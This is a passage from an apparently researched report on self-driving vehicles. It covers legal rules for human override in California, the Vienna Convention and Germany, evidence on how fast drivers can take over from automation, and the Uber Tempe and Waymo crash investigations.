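California's written requirements went further. According to an analysis from the California Legislature (2012), a May 2012 version of the state's bill required an override only if the technology needed a driver in the vehicle. Legislators dropped that condition before they passed the bill. *SB 1298* (California Legislature, 2012) required every manufacturer that applied to put an automated car on the road to certify that the operator could take control "in multiple manners", including through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The car had to alert the operator to any failure it detected, and it had to be able to stop completely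 if the operator did not or could not take over.

Yet the same law anticipated an empty driver's seat. It defined the operator as the person in that seat or, if nobody was there, whoever engaged the technology. It also told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to hold public hearings on cars with no driver inside. Although the law guaranteed working controls, it let the department decide whether safety required a driver to be present.

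### California's 2015 draft and 2018 permits

In December 2015 the department published draft rules for self-driving cars on sale. They required a licensed driver with a special certificate to be in the car, ready to take over at once. Google's two-seat prototype could not qualify because it had no steering wheel or pedals, and the company said it was "gravely disappointed".

The draft also made the driver responsible for monitoring the car at all times. This was stricter than the middle position because the driver could never look away. Buyers would have paid for a car that could drive itself and still have had to supervise it.

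The department changed course over the next two years, during which NHTSA told Google that a computer could count as a driver. In March 2017 the department proposed dropping the requirement for a person in the car, and the final rules took effect in April 2018. A company that wanted to test without a driver had to certify that its cars were Level 4 or 5, keep a two-way link to a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles. That October the department gave Waymo the first permit for driverless tests on the state's public roads. The rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so they did not cover heavy trucks.

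In less than three years, California went from requiring a ready driver to permitting an empty car. Officials did this by judging the whole vehicle, including its ability to stop by itself, so they no longer depended on a person to correct every failure.

### The Vienna Convention

Much of the world outside the United States follows the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8, as quoted by RTÉ, required every driver to "at all times be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". It was hard to see how someone reading behind the wheel met that rule. In 2018 researchers at Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, wrote that Level 3 driving had until recently seemed unlawful, or at least problematic.

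A UN working party agreed on an amendment in 2014 that took effect on 23 March 2016. International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* reports that a car may now take over driving tasks if its technology conforms to UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

Because of the first "or" in that condition, a system that meets the UN regulations satisfies the treaty whether or not the driver can override it. Systems that no UN regulation covers can satisfy it by letting the driver override them. For a Level 3 car on a European motorway, the guarantee of human control comes from UN Regulation 157, which makes exceptions for imminent collisions, though people sometimes attribute that guarantee to the amendment.

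Countries later went further and accepted a new Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022. Under the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), a car that uses an automated driving system can meet the treaty's requirement to have a driver. The system must comply with technical regulations and with a country's domestic law on its operation, and the provision applies only within that country. The treaty therefore no longer prevents governments from allowing cars without a human driver.

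### Germany's 2017 law

Germany wrote the middle position into law most fully. Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's copy of the Road Traffic Act, gives the rules that took effect in June 2017. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system manually at any time. While the system drives, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Whoever switches the system on remains the driver in law, even while the computer is steering.

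The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had criticized the draft that March. In its opinion, which appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), it objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks onto the driver and asked what counted as "obvious circumstances". If drivers had to keep monitoring the road, a missed speed limit sign would be obvious. If they had to look up now and then, sudden snowfall would be obvious. If they could turn away completely, perhaps only a dashboard full of flashing warning lights would be. The final Act did not specify which reading applied, though its requirement that drivers stay alert seems to rule out the last.

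The Bundesrat also wanted drivers to have both an override and an off switch. The Act kept the word "or" between the two, so German law by itself would accept a car with only an off switch.

The states also raised the problem of faults the computer misses. They pointed out that a danger could arise while the driver was using the system exactly as intended, say on a motorway in clear weather, and that the system might be unable to avert it. They asked the government to consider a duty to take over in that case, but the final list of duties doesn't include one. A driver who sees such a danger has the right to override, and other traffic rules may well oblige them to do so, but the section on automated driving doesn't mention this case, where an override is most valuable.

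Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles weakened the override. A "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre (Library of Congress, 2021). The Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) explains that the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor chooses it. It also explains that passengers can deactivate the system at any time, but the vehicle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition, so they can stop it but not drive it.

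EU rules are stricter still for fully automated vehicles that also have a driver's seat, and let the driver switch between manual and automated driving only while the vehicle is stopped. The rules are based on the assumption that a sudden handover at speed is more dangerous than letting the computer keep control until the vehicle stops.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Honda came first, in March 2021, with 100 Legend saloons leased in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot and BMW with Personal Pilot L3. All three systems worked mainly in slow traffic.

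| System | Where it worked | Top speed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot (2021) | Japanese motorways | 50 km/h | Congested traffic |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (Germany, 2022) | Approved stretches of motorway | 60 km/h; 95 km/h from 2025 | At launch, daylight and clear weather; at 95, only behind another vehicle in the right-hand lane |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (US, 2023) | Some highways in California and Nevada | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Clear daylight |
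| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (Germany, 2024) | Divided highways with live map data | 60 km/h | One lane only; also worked at night |

Digital Trends' *Mercedes Drive Pilot Test Drive* reports that the car still relied on the driver around emergency vehicles. It requested a takeover whenever it detected one, because it could not tell an ambulance trying to pass from a police car trying to pull it over. Reviewers also differed on how much a driver could look away. Digital Trends reported a warning for looking away too long, while Popular Science's *This new Mercedes self-driving system* described a driver free to stare at a phone.

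In Germany the option cost about €6,000. American owners paid $2,500 a year on top of buying the hardware, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. For someone who commutes 250 days a year, the annual fee comes to $10 a day to look away from the road in traffic jams, and only on certain highways when the sun is out. The number of people who paid isn't public, because Germany's licensing authority doesn't count cars with the option and the makers haven't published their sales.

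Mercedes dropped Level 3 from the new S-Class it unveiled in January 2026, and BMW announced around the same time that it would drop the system from its 7 Series. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had also shelved its Level 3 programme. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable but that the company would return to it if a business case emerged.

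Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the new S-Class has reached the United States without Drive Pilot, and that Mercedes plans to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. By late 2026, the two companies with approved Level 3 systems in Germany had both moved away from them, and no rival seems to have replaced them for private buyers in Europe or the United States. But in December 2025 China licensed two Level 3 models, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for trials on set roads in Chongqing and Beijing, and General Motors has promised a car for 2028 that lets the driver look away.

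Buyers were paying for permission to look away and got little use out of it at these speeds and on these roads, so poor sales are not evidence that the override failed. But Mercedes' replacement system gives up that permission, which was the new half of the middle position. It will steer, change lanes and overtake at up to 85 miles per hour with the driver's hands off the wheel, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech*. The driver can still override it but must watch the road the whole time.

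### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the middle position is that it leaves people responsible for what they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

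Her examples come from older kinds of automation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed, yet early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make errors, but they made them in a situation the automation had created, after it had left them with little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude.

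An override can strengthen this kind of blame, because a lawyer can ask why the driver didn't turn the wheel. But to use the wheel well, the driver would have had to know that something was wrong, work out what to do and have time to do it. The Bundesrat suggested allowing at least 1.5 to 2 seconds, plus a margin, for a human reaction. At 95 km/h a car travels about 50 metres in two seconds, and someone who has been reading may need much longer than that to react.

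German law shows how this could work. The person in the seat is still legally the driver, and courts presume the driver was at fault unless the driver can show proper care. Since the law allows drivers to turn their attention from the road, reading alone shouldn't count against them. But a driver who missed an "obvious" sign that they needed to take over has broken a duty, and the court will decide what was obvious when it already knows the outcome.

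After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge Uber and, in 2020, charged the safety driver. She was paid to watch the road, so the case against her was much stronger than it would be against a Level 3 owner. Still, the decision shows that the person in the seat is the easiest one to prosecute.

### When the manufacturer accepts liability

Carmakers can answer Elish by taking the responsibility themselves. Popular Science reported that Mercedes had accepted legal liability for Drive Pilot's actions while the system was engaged. This is a good but partial answer, because Mercedes designed the software, can correct it in every car, and can bear the cost of a crash far more easily than a driver can. Accepting liability also gives Mercedes a reason to approve the system only for conditions the system can handle, which may be why the approved conditions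 were so narrow.

The promise is weakest when the car asks the driver to take over, because the driver has a legal duty to respond. If they respond late or badly, the company can argue that the crash was their fault. The car's records can show the order of events, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to respond. The company can also pay damages on the driver's behalf, but the driver would still have to serve any prison sentence.

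Compensation is also more complicated than the promise suggests. According to the Bundestag's researchers, the owner of a car in Germany is liable for the harm it causes even without fault, up to €10 million for injuries when an automated system was driving. The owner's insurer pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but these attempts often fail because software faults are hard to prove. The Bundesrat foresaw this in 2017 and wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable in proportion to how much of the driving their systems did. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive that counts software as a product and makes such claims easier to prove.

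A better remedy is to separate the right to override from the blame for not using it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 does this for approved self-driving cars. While the system is on, a company would answer for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", would not be prosecuted for it. That person could still take the wheel, and would become responsible again after doing so or after the time to respond to a takeover request ran out. The company would be responsible for faults the system misses, even if an alert person might have caught them.

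Manufacturers may find that bargain expensive. S&P Global says Level 3 and supervised systems have developed so differently because the carmaker is liable for the first and the driver for the second. A company that sells a supervised system can offer more roads and higher speeds at less legal risk, while its customers can still override the system and remain liable for its driving.

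## Can a person take over in time?

Regulation 157's ten-second countdown assumes that someone who has been watching a film can be driving again within that time. The three positions on who should control the vehicle differ first on whether people can do this, and the answer depends heavily on who notices the problem.

In a requested takeover, the computer detects something it can't handle, such as roadworks, and sounds an alarm, and the person, who may have been using a phone, starts driving. In an unprompted takeover, the computer fails to detect the danger, so the person has to see it, realise that the computer won't deal with it, and act. Level 3 cars rely on requested takeovers. A driver-seat requirement for trucks relies mostly on unprompted ones, because a Level 4 truck that detects its own trouble can stop without help. Researchers know much more about requested takeovers than about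 unprompted ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case that automation turns people into poor backups. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think the operator is unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

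Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may do the same, like a driver who swerves too far and then overcorrects. The machine hands over when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.

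The operator also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to work with.

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Bainbridge concluded from experiments of this kind that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She therefore thought an automatic alarm should do the watching, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed.

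Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. A better computer can still make the road safer, even if the driver gets worse at catching its errors. In an invented example, a truck's computer makes 100 serious errors over a given distance and the driver catches 90, so 10 get through. A later version makes 10 errors, and the driver, now bored and out of practice, catches only half. Five get through, which is safer, but the driver now catches 5 errors instead of 90. The Teamsters' framework would keep the operator at every level of automation, including the highest, where this effect is strongest.

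Bainbridge's evidence came from dials and control panels, and a windscreen gives people more to look at. But her work also counts against relying on a driver in the many highway emergencies that take only seconds. She wrote that a person can handle a failure if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A process that fails within seconds and without warning, she wrote, needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers who can't provide one shouldn't build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

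### Touching the wheel is not regaining control

Researchers usually time a takeover from the request to the start of manual driving, but they disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate action, which they commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the later point. They note that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, while the time they need to understand the road and decide what to do varies.

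A driver can act deliberately and still not have the car under control. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested drivers in a simulator whose automation switched off either at regular intervals or when they had looked away from the road for too long. With no advance request to take over, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle safety conference, cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

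This explains why published takeover times look so inconsistent. Averages of two seconds and 15 seconds can both be right if one measures the time until the driver first presses the brake and the other the time until the driver is properly driving.

### Five seconds' warning or seven

The best-known experiment on requested takeovers is *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), which put 32 BMW employees in a BMW driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 120 kilometres per hour while they did a visual puzzle on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes the car in front swerved away to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and an alarm sounded. Half the drivers got the alarm five seconds before they would have hit the wreck, and half got it seven seconds before. A separate group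 drove the same road by hand.

| | Five seconds' warning | Seven seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Hardest acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Hardest acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who had more time used some of it before they acted. The same laboratory later used the same two warnings to time what drivers did before their first deliberate action. Drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, so their hands were already on the wheel for part of the time before they acted.

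How well people drive after taking over matters more than how quickly they react. Drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. With five seconds' warning, three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those changing lanes looked over their shoulder. The researchers had left the next lane empty and thought some drivers would have collided with another vehicle if it had been occupied.

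After exclusions, the experiment had only 28 drivers who used automation and 13 who drove manually. The groups given five and seven seconds of warning did not differ significantly in how violently they manoeuvred, so the experiment is weak evidence that seven seconds is better than five. It is much stronger evidence that neither warning gave people enough time to drive as well as they would have if they had been driving all along. Even so, seven seconds became a common warning time in later experiments.

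### Takeovers without the hurry

Most real handovers should not be emergencies, because a car can usually predict when its exit is coming. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked them to take control or give it back. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. Participants watched the road on one drive and read on another.

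The median time to take control was about 4.5 seconds for people watching the road and about 6 seconds for people reading. The average was just under 3 seconds in the 25 earlier papers the two researchers reviewed, most of which described urgent situations. The slowest response took 21 seconds among people reading and nearly 26 seconds among people watching the road.

These times partly reflect choice, because nobody was about to crash and a driver might finish a sentence before taking over. The clock also stopped only when the driver pressed a button on a touchscreen in the centre console. A driver who took 20 seconds to answer a non-urgent request could probably respond faster if a lorry were stopped ahead. But the experiment also made taking over easier, because nobody had gone more than 45 seconds without driving and everyone had about a dozen chances to practise.

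In *Transition to Manual* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton ran the same test on English motorways with 12 people in a Tesla Model S. The median time to take over was 3.1 seconds, about a second and a half faster than in the simulator, and the slowest driver took just over 15. These drivers had taken extended training for insurance purposes, were not reading, and had a safety driver in the passenger seat ready to prompt them. The researchers argue that carmakers should design for slow drivers as well as the average one.

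### What makes a takeover slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, covering both requested takeovers and reactions to events on the road. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. People took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already taken over once in the experiment, and when the alert made a sound or vibrated. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect. Conditions that raised the average also tended to make people's times vary more, so the slowest drivers were delayed most.

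Traffic can slow a driver's response more than a phone call does, because a busy road gives the driver more to understand before acting. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger drivers took 2.6 seconds to respond on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds on a busy one, while a phone call added less than 0.4 seconds at any level of traffic.

Fatigue is harder to define because it has several forms. Liang and colleagues separate drowsiness, the urge to sleep, from the broader mental exhaustion that hours of passive monitoring can cause. Monotony can exhaust a driver without making them sleepy, and both conditions leave less attention for understanding what is happening on the road.

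Practice helps drivers take over, at least over a short period. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. Those who had switched control before, or were familiar with automated vehicles, were less likely to respond slowly to a takeover request. Doing something else during the automated drive made slow responses more likely. Familiarity reduced mental workload when drivers chose to take over, but had no significant effect when the car demanded it.

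Ten seconds is probably enough for most alert people watching a film to take over, if they only have to start driving. In an experiment with urgent requests on a quiet road, people watching videos took about two seconds on average. In another, with ten seconds' warning, individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that the warning times researchers recommend average nearly nine seconds, about six more than the 2.65 seconds a typical takeover requires. Ten seconds is slightly longer than that average, but it is too short for drivers who take 15 or 20.

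A longer warning isn't always better. Huang and Pitts, whom Liang and colleagues cite, caution that drivers may think a very early takeover request is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will need and add a margin. That could work well for a motorway exit, but it can't work for a hazard that the sensors detect five seconds away, because the car can't warn the driver any earlier.

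### Drivers who get no warning

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, reported early results from Southampton's driving simulator. Automation reduced drivers' workload, but a significant proportion of them could not effectively reclaim control when it failed without prompting them to take over. In the team's experiment with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, a third of the drivers did not regain control before a collision, even though they had been steering the whole time and only needed to brake.

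A later American simulator test with 60 drivers did not find this penalty. Each person drove for 35 minutes and twice met braking too severe for the cruise control to handle. Drivers using cruise control responded no worse than those driving without it. But the researchers were comparing warnings, so the car alerted its driver with an icon and a sound, a vibrating seat or a pulse of the brakes. Drivers were therefore prompted to take over instead of having to notice the need themselves, which may explain much of the difference.

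Whether drivers react in time also depends on the kind of danger. In a simulator experiment by de Winter and Stanton, people reacted quickly to obvious events such as a stop sign, a pedestrian crossing or a car braking in front. Their average response to the stop sign was under a second. Yet they often did nothing when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly. Such a failure is harder to spot than a pedestrian because the driver has to notice that something expected has not happened.

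Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as Bainbridge warned. In January 1997 ice built up on the wings of Comair flight 3272 as it descended towards Detroit, and the aircraft began to roll left. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter the roll, and gave no alert when the roll passed 25 degrees, the most it was allowed to command. At 45 degrees it disconnected. Within seconds the aircraft had rolled almost upside down, and all 29 people aboard died. Investigators suggested that a pilot with a hand on the wheel would probably have felt the problem. A truck driver holding the wheel might feel the computer steering against a soft tyre, but a driver with their hands off the wheel would not.

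Even drivers who are watching react more slowly when the car is doing some of the driving. Eriksson and colleagues put an ordinary driver's reaction to a sudden event at about one second. Drivers whose car was controlling speed, or speed and steering, needed another 1.1 to 1.5 seconds when the automation failed.

Professional test drivers take over faster than drivers in laboratory studies. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events on public roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The gap between these times and laboratory ones probably has more to do with the drivers than with the difference between real cars and simulators, which is how Liang and colleagues explain it. Test drivers are paid to expect failures and usually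 keep their hands close to the wheel.

These are the figures closest to what the Teamsters propose, and they are good. But California, which collected such reports, asked companies for the time between an alert to the driver and the driver taking control, so the figures measure how fast a trained person responds to an alarm. A fault that nobody notices has no takeover time and doesn't raise the average.

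### The distances at 65 miles per hour

At 65 miles per hour, a truck travels 29 metres every second. Once a loaded truck starts braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, the rate used earlier to compare it with a car, it needs another 94 metres to stop on a dry road.

| Time before the driver brakes | Who might take this long | Distance covered first | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
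| 2 seconds | A driver watching the road when the computer fails | 58 m | 152 m |
| 7 seconds | A reader answering an unhurried request | 203 m | 297 m |
| 30 seconds | Otto's estimate for a driver in the sleeper berth | 872 m | 966 m |

A person in the sleeper berth can't help in a highway emergency, whatever licence they hold. Whether someone in the driver's seat can help depends partly on when they must brake.

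At full speed, the truck would cover its 94-metre braking distance in 3.2 seconds. So if an alarm sounds five seconds before the truck would hit a stopped car, the driver has 1.8 seconds to get the brakes fully on. Seven seconds' warning leaves 3.8 seconds, and ten leaves 6.8.

Gold's drivers, given five seconds to take over, first braked after 2.06 seconds on average. A loaded truck travelling at 65 miles per hour that began full braking then would still hit the car at nearly 20 miles per hour. Given seven seconds, the drivers braked after 3.10 seconds on average, which would be soon enough to stop the truck, but roughly one in six would not stop in time. The comparison is crude, since those people were in a simulated car and could steer round the obstacle, but it errs in the driver's favour by assuming that everyone brakes as hard as possible.

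If the truck braked at the moment it sounded the five-second alarm, it would stop about 50 metres short of the obstacle. A truck's computer should therefore brake for obstacles by itself, as Regulation 157 requires of cars. The computer would then ask a person to take over only for more distant problems, such as the end of a mapped road, where a truck without a driver could pull over.

A driver has a better chance of preventing a crash when the computer misses the obstacle. Suppose the truck normally slows for stopped traffic at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, so it starts braking 211 metres away. If it doesn't, the driver has about four seconds before the truck is 94 metres away, the last point at which braking hard would prevent a crash. A driver who is watching, knows where the truck usually slows, and takes 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to react can brake in time. One who glances at a phone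 for two seconds at the wrong moment probably can't. A supervising driver can take over in time from some failures that the computer can't handle, but only if they are already paying attention when the failure happens.

### The limits of simulators

Zhang and colleagues found that almost all of their 129 experiments used simulators. This was sensible, because staging an unexpected crash on a motorway would be unethical, but it limits what we can conclude about trucks.

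People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower or more careless. The Tesla drivers took over faster on a real motorway, although their training and the Tesla's simpler controls could explain some of the difference. Eriksson and colleagues still argue that simulators rank situations correctly, because takeover times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. They sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, however, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The result is evidence that the times are spread in a similar way, with a few very slow takeovers in each setting, but it doesn't establish that a situation which slows people in the simulator will slow them equally on the road.

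Volunteers in experiments also know that something is going to happen. Ansar and Farooq measured an average reaction time of 2.63 seconds to a takeover request, then multiplied it by 1.35 to get 3.55 seconds, using a factor that road designers apply to account for surprise. The correction is reasonable, and its size suggests how much of a real driver's delay an experiment can miss.

The larger gap is that Gold's volunteers rode for only about a quarter of an hour before the alarm, while a truck driver might supervise for ten hours a day and see no serious error for months. Bainbridge would expect attention and skill to decline over those months, which a short experiment can't reproduce. An experiment with BMW employees also can't show how a trucker with 27 years' experience would do, though experience of driving is not the same as experience of supervising.

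Average takeover times don't show the cases that matter most. In their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, warn that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They also note that their analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

### Cameras and shift limits

A company can try to keep the driver attentive. The hand sensors and cameras that help a car judge a pull on the wheel can also trigger an alarm when the driver lets go or looks away for too long. Liang and colleagues consider a driver's gaze a strong predictor of a delayed response, but they class the evidence as still emerging and note that gaze tracking can fail in poor light or when something blocks the camera. They rate wheel and pedal sensors as widely validated. Devices that try to measure mental state,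 such as heart-rate monitors, are more experimental and easily disrupted by movement.

A camera can help a good deal with phone use and closed eyes, but it can't establish that a person looking at the road is thinking about it. Bainbridge described the same weakness in an older remedy, which was to make plant operators keep a written log. She pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drivers could likewise learn to pass a camera's checks by facing forward without paying attention.

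The system also has to respond when the driver fails the check. Switching off the automation, as in one condition that Merat and colleagues tested, hands the vehicle to a person known to be distracted. A truck that can reach a safe stop would do better to slow down and pull over, although a truck that can do this reliably has less need of the driver.

Limits on working hours help keep people from falling asleep, but they do little about attention that begins to fail after about half an hour, since an 11-hour driving day contains 22 such periods. Two trained people taking turns watching would fit the vigilance research better, but this would mean paying twice for the labour that automation is supposed to save.

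Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Scandaglia's proposed minimum of manual operation for railway engineers would do much the same, and a trucking company could adopt the idea cheaply by having drivers handle the first and last miles of each trip. This would keep drivers in practice at steering and braking and break up the monotony, but it would not prepare them for computer failures of a kind they have never seen. For that, Bainbridge recommended simulator training in general strategies, and she warned that people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a simulator that closely matches the real machine.

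## Do drivers in the seat prevent crashes?

An attentive driver can catch some of the computer's errors. Whether this reduces crashes depends on how drivers behave over thousands of hours and how often they take over when they shouldn't. Several crashes since 2018 happened with a safety driver at the controls, and in some of them the driver made things worse.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

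| Seconds before impact | Computer | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
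| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the driver turned the wheel | Steered left at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its type, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, none of which appeared to be heading into the car's path.

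Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert, slowed gently and left the rest to the driver. The driver got no alert when the pause began. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency would have about halved the impact speed.

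The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake unit could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the car's own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, when the British group Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

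The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and on her previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had finished a three-week training course and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber banned phones and told drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel, and a camera filmed her throughout. But managers rarely checked the recordings. They had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

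The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That limit seems too short, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time left at full speed, and a car covers ground more slowly while it brakes. At the braking rate that police measured, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop, so it could have gone another 170 feet first, which takes about 2.6 seconds. Drivers in simulator experiments took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to react when automation failed without warning, so an attentive supervisor would probably have stopped the car, with little time to spare.

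The Tempe crash is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a person in the seat will watch the road. Uber's arrangement met much of what Nevada's bill would require of truck operators, including training and a seat within reach of the controls. The driver's presence also made the computer's design more dangerous, because no company could sensibly have put the one-second pause in a car with nobody aboard. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, left Volvo's braking on and removed the pause.

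### Two Waymo crashes

In June 2018, a Waymo safety driver who was alone in a minivan appeared to doze off about an hour into the drive, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relies on a report by The Information. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the computer. He slept through a bell and another alert, and the minivan hit the median of a California freeway. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then put two safety drivers in its cars on night shifts.

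An empty minivan would probably not have crashed, because the computer was driving normally until the driver pressed the pedal. Regulation 157's override rules might also have prevented the crash. Under those rules, the car would have kept steering unless he had a hand on the wheel, and it could have braked to a stop in its lane when he did not respond.

The driver in the second crash was awake and reacted quickly. On 19 October 2018 a Waymo minivan was travelling at 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View when a car on the left began to merge into its lane. The driver took over and moved right, into the path of a motorcycle overtaking at 28 mph. The rider went to hospital. Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault* (2018) takes these details from Waymo's collision report to the state.

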